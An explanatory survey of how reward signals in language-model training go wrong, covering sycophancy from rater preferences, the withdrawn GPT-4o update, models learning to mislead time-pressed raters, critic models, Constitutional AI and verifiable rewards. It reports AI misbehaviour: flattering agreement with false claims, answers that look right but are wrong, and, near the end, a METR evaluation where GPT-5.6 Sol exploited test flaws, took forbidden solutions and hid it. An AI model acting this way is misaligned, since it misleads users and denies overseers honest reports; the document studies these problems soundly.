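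This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every round works as well as the first and that the distances can be added together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a study by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

The simplest defence is to stop training before quality falls, but developers can't use the reward model's score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising even as answers get worse. With DPO, the training loss doesn't help either. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on comparisons was clearly related to the quality of the summaries. Developers therefore need to measure quality separately at several points in training, for example with new human ratings.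 These ratings can reveal that a policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes, but not that it is exploiting mistakes the raters themselves make.

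## Why rated models agree too readily with their users

Raters are likely to make the mistake of rewarding agreement with the user. A user who believes something false may prefer an answer that confirms it, and a rater may prefer that answer too. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts warrant correction or qualification.

### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses "sycophancy" only for agreement with a false belief that the prompt reveals. Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure. If the model wrongly says yes, the answer is sycophantic if the user's guess influenced it. If the model would have said yes anyway, it doesn't know the answer.

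*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers agreement with users' preferences and self-assessments as well as with their factual claims. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out that much agreement is right, so a test that counted all agreement as failure would penalise a model for confirming that the Earth orbits the Sun. Their grader, a language model, first gives each of the user's claims one of seven labels, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags any answer that fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

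A model can be sycophantic without openly agreeing with the user. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the model replies that the science is "complex and still debated", treating a settled question as open to avoid contradicting the user. But a model can normally accept a user's claim that their boss yelled at them without being sycophantic. The grader's flags matched the majority vote of three human labellers, all co-authors of the paper, on 92% of 299 answers.

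### Early evidence from raters and reward models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in the ratings in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and used the reward model for Claude 2 to select the highest-scoring ones (best-of-N selection). These answers were consistently more sycophantic than those selected with a comparison model the researchers called "non-sycophantic".

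The Claude 2 reward model was trained on AI judgments as well as human ones, so this result alone doesn't show that the human raters were responsible. But Sharma and colleagues also tested people directly, and found that both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic answer above a correct one. According to Shapira and colleagues, the same work showed that raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

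### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By 27 April it was clear that the update had a problem, and the next day the company began restoring the previous version.

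The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores a correction 1 point higher than agreement, while the click reward scores agreement 2 points higher than a correction. If the click reward has 10% of the total weight, the correction leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points. If it has 40%, agreement leads by 0.2 points.

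OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from the effects of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. The company had given the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. OpenAI said in a shorter note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doesn't think people understand all the ways it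 can go wrong.

### When optimisation makes agreement more common

Shapira and colleagues calculate when training against a reward makes a trait more common. They start from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength b, which multiplies the old probability of an answer with reward r by exp(r/b) / Z. (They write the formula with β, which is 1/b.) Let g be 1 for answers that agree with a user's false claim and 0 for all others. Then

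change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, exp(r/b)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Since Z is always positive, the share rises exactly when agreement is positively correlated, under the starting model, with the exponentiated reward. In other words, exp(r/b) has to be higher on average for agreeing answers than for the rest.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with a false claim, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting it. The odds of agreement start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With b = 1, they rise to 0.25 × e^0.5 = 0.41, so 29% of answers agree. With b = 0.25, they rise to 0.25 × e² = 1.85, so 65% agree.

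Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.5 in reward means that 62% of raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction. A moderate preference among raters can therefore turn a model that usually corrects this mistake into one that usually confirms it.

The starting share matters too. If only 0.1% of the model's answers agreed with the claim at first, the same reward gap would raise the share to only 0.7% at b = 0.25. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts is almost immune. But this protection depends on moderate optimisation. With InstructGPT's b of 0.02, the formula implies that nearly every answer would agree in both cases, although real training normally stops long before it reaches the ideal policy.

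The average reward can also be misleading under strong optimisation. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while corrections score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreeing answers then have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3. The table shows the outcome if 20% of answers agreed at first.

| b | Share of agreeing answers after optimisation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 4% |

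When agreeing answers score higher on average but a few excellent corrections score very high, weak optimisation makes agreement more common, while strong optimisation favours those corrections. If a few agreeing answers had the very high scores instead, strong optimisation would make the model more sycophantic, even though corrections scored better on average.

Shapira and colleagues use the term "mixed pair" for a comparison between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. In an idealised reward model with unlimited data, any gap in average reward between agreement and correction comes from these pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in these pairs. Raters may choose it because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes would matter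 most when raters write their own prompts, so the researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that collecting comparisons this way produces more sycophantic models.

### Testing the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are with factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or responded to the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" A language model answered each prompt 64 times under instructions to support the user's position and 64 times under instructions to put accuracy first. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers.

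On about 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. On those prompts, training would push a model towards repeating the mistake. The figures were similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion weights.

The researchers divided the prompts into two groups according to whether the reward model scored agreement higher, then applied best-of-N selection to a different model. As N increased, sycophantic answers became more common in the group where agreement scored higher and less common in the other. This is partly expected, since the same reward model defined the groups and selected the answers. But the groups were based on answers that another model had been instructed to write, and the difference also appeared in answers that the second model had not been told to slant. In a separate comparison, a model trained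 with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

The 30 to 40% figure may not measure a preference for agreement alone. The model had instructions not to admit in the agreeing answers that the user could be wrong, so these answers may have sounded more confident or encouraging. Reward models might score that style higher regardless of content, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts also contain no false claim to correct. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

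### What raters chose in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to three sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the user; in Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public site voted; and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other one, and how often it was less agreeable. The last column gives the corresponding difference for answers flagged as inappropriate agreement.

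| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Raters did prefer more agreeable answers on average, but often where agreement was right. They also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged the user, so part of the apparent taste for agreement is a taste for accuracy. The picture changes with the type of claim:

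| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The figures for invalid moral claims are the most worrying, because agreement is least appropriate there. Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer to these claims by a wide margin, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

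This contrast is consistent with the suspicion that raters who write their own prompts favour agreement more. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, while many prompts in Community Alignment have ten or more raters, who can't all have written them. But the datasets also differ in their instructions, the kinds of claims users make and the people who rate the answers, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference matters.

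Comparisons can train a reward model to favour agreement even when the raters chose well. If most of the users' claims in a dataset are true, agreement with the user predicts the rater's choice, much as water in the background of a photo predicts a waterbird. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones may then reward agreement with both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this, but they analysed the comparisons without training a model on them.

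The numbers also depend on which language model grades the answers. On a shared set of answers, the grader flagged 42% as inappropriate agreement, while another model given the same instructions flagged 31%. But all three models used as graders found preferred answers more agreeable in every dataset.

### How much a small preference can grow

The two papers seem to disagree. Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as part of what people prefer, which optimisation then amplifies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their results weaken the broad explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter users. But training could add more than two points of sycophancy even though the gap in the comparisons is two points.

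Most of the comparisons don't show whether raters prefer flagged answers, because the grader flagged both answers or neither. In HH-RLHF, it flagged only the preferred answer in 8.8% of comparisons and only the rejected one in 6.4%, so raters chose the flagged answer in 58% of these mixed pairs. The log-odds, ln(8.8/6.4) = 0.32, give a rough estimate of the reward gap. The table uses this estimate in the formula for the ideal policy, again assuming that 20% of the starting model's answers are sycophantic.

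| Dataset | Mixed pairs in which raters chose the flagged answer | Share at b = 1 | Share at b = 0.25 | Share at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 26% | 47% | 86% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 24% | 37% | 68% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

The calculation is too simple to predict how real chatbots behave. It gives every sycophantic answer the same extra reward, treats all prompts alike, ignores everything else that distinguishes the two answers and assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. Still, it shows that the seemingly negligible preference in the first two datasets could matter a great deal after strong optimisation, while the one in Community Alignment probably wouldn't.

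So the papers differ less on the mechanism than on how widespread the preference is, and even on that they are fairly close. A reward gap on 30 to 40% of prompts is also a local effect, since the reward favours correction on most prompts. Neither paper tests this directly by training the same model on each of the three datasets and measuring how often it agrees with false claims and with true ones.

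### Agreement from rubrics and user profiles

Models can also become more sycophantic when no humans rate their answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on scores from an AI judge that followed a written rubric. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make the judge reward agreement. For each value, a language model wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that suppressed it. None of the emphasising rubrics mentioned sycophancy, but the one for social harmony favoured answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

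After 1,000 training steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, compared with 36.93% for rubrics that suppressed it. The gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points at step 1,000, as one would expect if optimisation amplifies a bias in the judge. A neutral rubric led to 37.89%, so emphasising a value added only about two points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

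Describing the user in the prompt had a larger effect, without any further training. The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages, each written as if by a particular invented person and designed to invite agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, from about 22% to 29%. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect of the right profile shrank to 3.87 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, maths and coding questions separated it from the message.

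Every model became more sycophantic when given the profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. How a model uses such information therefore seems to depend a lot on its training. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because real users reveal their views less clearly than invented ones. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

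### Penalising agreement

Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example in which agreement earned 0.5 too much, a penalty of 0.5 would bring its share back to 20%, whatever the value of b. If rewards vary within each group of answers, Shapira and colleagues calculate the penalty as

b × ln(m₁/m₀),

where m₁ is the starting model's average of exp(r/b) for agreeing answers and m₀ is the average for the others. If the result is negative, no penalty is necessary. They prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that training would otherwise produce. It therefore changes as little else as possible, but it also leaves the original 20% in place.

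Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not test it. They cite 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the answers chosen by best-of-N less sycophantic. A separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single penalty for all false claims.

The penalty requires an automatic way to detect agreement, such as another language model or a linear probe. Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can support a claim by leaving things out. A policy could also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, much as it can exploit a reward model.

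Developers also have to know which claims are false. Suppose a user makes a true claim, 80% of the starting model's answers agree with it, and the reward is otherwise the same for all answers. If developers mistakenly applied the 0.5 penalty to agreement, the share of answers that agree would fall to 35% at b = 0.25, so the model would fail to confirm most true claims of this kind.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prefer to start with the comparisons. They suggest checking which kinds of claims the data cover, and weighting the comparisons so that the model isn't rewarded for agreeing when users need correcting. This is similar to giving extra weight to photographs of waterbirds on land, and it needs the same kind of extra information, because someone must first find out which of the users' claims are wrong.

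## Answers that raters cannot judge, and other sources of reward

A mistake that a rater misses earns the same reward as a correct answer, so ratings reward whatever looks right to the rater in the time available. Suppose raters approve 90% of a model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, raters approve 60% overall. Approval rises to 66%, with the same average reward, whether training makes 60% of the answers correct or makes the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 42% of them.

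### Mistakes that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval has this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers could check whether the model's work was actually correct because careful readers without a time limit had determined the right answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with 34 tests on average.

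The models were small, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. The researchers fine-tuned them on example answers and then trained them with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar answers. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the few simple tests students tended to write. The last two columns of the table cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after this training.

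| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier. But the reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

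An attempt to repeat part of this result failed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. The code cut off the passages so early that the model usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model didn't see the passage. After correcting the problems in the reading experiment with Chatbot Arena votes, they found no evidence for the original claim. They didn't repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the models for the other two experiments.

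Wen and colleagues defend their setup as realistic, because raters with little time can't check long texts either. Their critics agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is therefore best read as evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in a well-built training run.

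Confident wording can hide mistakes even without such training. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, including a cautious and an authoritative one. Crowdworkers who couldn't see the style instructions marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

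Overall, the crowdworkers found too few errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there. The researchers admit their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

Other raters gave the answers an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered this score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall score, though this doesn't prove that it caused the higher scores. Raters also seem to let their general impression influence their judgment of the facts. They marked answers to a different prompt as less factual, even though they had instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

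A reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward confidence more than accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this in Llama 2 13B Chat, which its developers had trained on a large number of human preferences. It sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

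### Critics that point out mistakes

One way to improve ratings is to help raters notice mistakes. In Xing's model of limited attention, such help is useful to the extent that it raises the attention factor. Choosing more informative pairs for raters to compare can't make up for their inattention.

At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, as they describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They called it CriticGPT and trained it in three steps:

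1. Contractors put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote down what they had changed.
2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bugs were, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found them.
3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained the critic to score well on it.

The human reviewers used for comparison came from the contractors who trained ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. The human reviewers wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the programming library involved.

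CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. False alarms can outnumber real finds if serious mistakes are rare. If 100 out of 1,000 answers contain a serious mistake, a critic that finds 80 of them and raises a false alarm on 20% of the other 900 answers makes 80 justified complaints and 180 unjustified ones. A longer list of complaints catches more real bugs but also includes more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for training.

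Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced critiques about as complete as the model's, with fewer false alarms, though still more than people working alone. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and only occasionally added their own.

CriticGPT also found mistakes in ChatGPT's training data, including in answers that weren't code. It reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Other contractors checked the answers in which it reported a problem, and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found a problem that serious in only 6%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some contractors may have trusted its critiques too readily.

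Such trust depends on how the help is presented. *Human-AI Complementarity (2025)* tested several kinds of help from a fact-checking model. Raters relied too much on the model's verdict when it came with evidence and reasoning, or with a statement of confidence. When they saw only search results or a debate between two sides, they did no better than without help if the model was right and no worse if it was wrong, possibly because they ignored the help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to defer to the assistant every time, which would remove the benefit of having a person check. It also describes combining separate labels from people and AI instead of showing one to the other.

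Critic models still depend heavily on people, who insert the bugs, rank the critiques and decide which complaints are justified. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without the comparisons that used inserted bugs, the critics did much worse on automated tests. The researchers also assumed, but did not test, that training a chatbot on the improved ratings would make it better. A critic's consistent mistakes could end up in the ratings and make the chatbot worse.

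### AI feedback under written principles

An AI can also replace the rater for some comparisons. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The first stage uses supervised fine-tuning:

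1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.
2. The same model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt, with a new principle each time.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones so that it stays useful.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with AI comparisons:

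1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. Another language model reads both answers and a principle, and gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
3. A reward model trains on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model on this reward, as in RLHF.

The AI's probabilities carry more information than its choice of answer alone. If it gives answer A a 0.7 probability of being better than answer B, the reward model's loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 more than B. Bai and colleagues found that these probabilities worked much better as labels than the choices alone.

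The researchers also tried letting the AI reason step by step before choosing. Its probabilities then tended to be close to 0 or 1, and the trained model's answers became more extreme. A probability of 0.99 would set a target score gap of 4.6. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which reduces the largest target gap to 0.41.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than models trained on human ratings of harmlessness, and it almost never avoided a sensitive question with a stock reply. But part of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than from the switch to AI raters. The earlier human raters had often rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the new evaluation had instructions to prefer answers that explained the problem.

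Too much training against the AI's judgments also caused over-optimisation. The model became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. The criticisms in the first stage were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. Large models did nearly as well when they rewrote an answer without criticising it first.

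The method uses no human labels for harmlessness, but it still relies on people. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the researchers provided the principles and worked examples for the AI to follow. The model that wrote and revised the first answers had learned from human ratings of helpfulness. People also made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the models.

Anyone can read written principles, but nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of ratings by reading them. Developers can also change a principle without collecting new human ratings. But Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and thought that a wider group of people should develop future versions.

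### Rubrics and AI judges

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" applies to many prompts. A rubric can be much more specific. For a question about a painkiller, it might give 5 points for the correct maximum dose, 3 for a warning about alcohol and 2 for plain language. An AI judge checks each item, and the total becomes the reward.

Domain experts or a language model can write such rubrics. In the experiment on rubrics and sycophancy, researchers chose the values and a model wrote the text. Whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate what matters. If the rubric has no item about kidney disease, an answer that is dangerous for kidney patients can still get 10 out of 10. Training also encourages the policy to do the minimum that satisfies each item, for example by including a vague sentence about alcohol that a lenient judge accepts.

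AI judges make systematic errors. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) reported that they can favour an answer because of its position or length, and that some may favour their own answers. Developers can cancel out a preference for the first answer by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A preference for long answers is harder to remove, because a longer answer may also contain more useful information. An AI judge that agrees with human raters may still make these errors, because hurried raters make some of them too.

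### Rewards from automatic checks

A program computes a verifiable reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests on it, so the reward needs no rater or AI judge.

*DeepSeek-R1 (2025)* made this approach famous. DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. The rewards came from fixed rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the right format. GRPO then used these rewards to update the model.

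This taught R1-Zero to solve difficult problems without examples of human reasoning, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. The rules rewarded a correct final answer, so confusing text on the way to it cost nothing. The full DeepSeek-R1 therefore went through four stages, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training (2024)*, in an updated version, describes in more detail:

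1. supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning
2. reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rules that rewarded correctness, format and keeping to one language
3. supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, including the best of the model's own answers and material unrelated to reasoning
4. reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts, with reward models for preferences in addition to the rules.

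Mathematics and code suit this method because someone can define success before seeing the answer, and a computer can then easily check millions of attempts. Advice on whether to leave a job cannot be checked this way, because different answers may be good for different people and the consequences may take years to appear. A rule could check whether the advice mentions savings or has fewer than 300 words, but not whether it is wise. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training therefore needed another kind of reward for helpfulness and harmlessness.

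The checks still need people or other models to supply problems, correct solutions and tests, and they are only as thorough as those tests. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward also came from an automatic check, but it used only two simple tests. Suppose a wrong program has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would pass two tests 25% of the time, but 34 tests only about once in 17 billion attempts. Real tests overlap, so extra tests protect much less than this, but two tests still leave a lot of room for wrong programs to pass.

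Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning untested. A model may reach the correct number through two mistakes that cancel out, and training will reinforce both.

### Passing the check without doing the task

More capable models can find unintended ways to pass a check. A clear case came from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

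In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just presented as its new flagship in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card (2026)*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol exploited flaws in the test setup, obtained solutions it wasn't supposed to see, and tried to hide this.

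The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks and normally counts cheating as failure. The magazine R&D World gives all three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
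| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The way cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the attempts with cheating are left out.

Leaving the attempts out sounds like a fair compromise, but it removed much of the data on the longest tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, because METR had received sensitive information.)

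These were tests of a finished model, so they don't prove that verifiable rewards taught it to cheat. But if a developer used the same checks as a reward and didn't detect the cheating, training would reinforce it as strongly as an honest solution. Learning to cheat on programming tasks may also make a model more deceptive elsewhere, as happened in the Anthropic experiment.

Developers can fix a loophole once they know about it, but an automatic score alone doesn't reveal one. To find one, someone has to define what counts as cheating and examine how the model got its result. METR could do this partly because OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning. A second AI can check more attempts than people can read, but the model being trained may then learn to cheat in ways the second AI misses.

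### What people still rate in 2026

Developers still have people rate chatbots' answers, despite these alternatives. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily mainly judge helpfulness and style, which fits an approach where automatic checks reward correct solutions and people judge qualities that no program can check. Anthropic also uses human review.

This evidence comes from leaked documents and a statement to journalists, not from the companies' technical reports. It doesn't show how much of a current model's reward comes from people, or how many of their human ratings developers use to train reward models rather than to evaluate finished models.

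Published training recipes can also be ambiguous. A stage that trains a model on "human preferences" may not use new human ratings, because a reward model can also learn from AI judgments. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 learned from both. To know what people contributed, a reader would need to know who made the comparisons, who wrote the principles or rubrics, and how often a person checked the AI's decisions.
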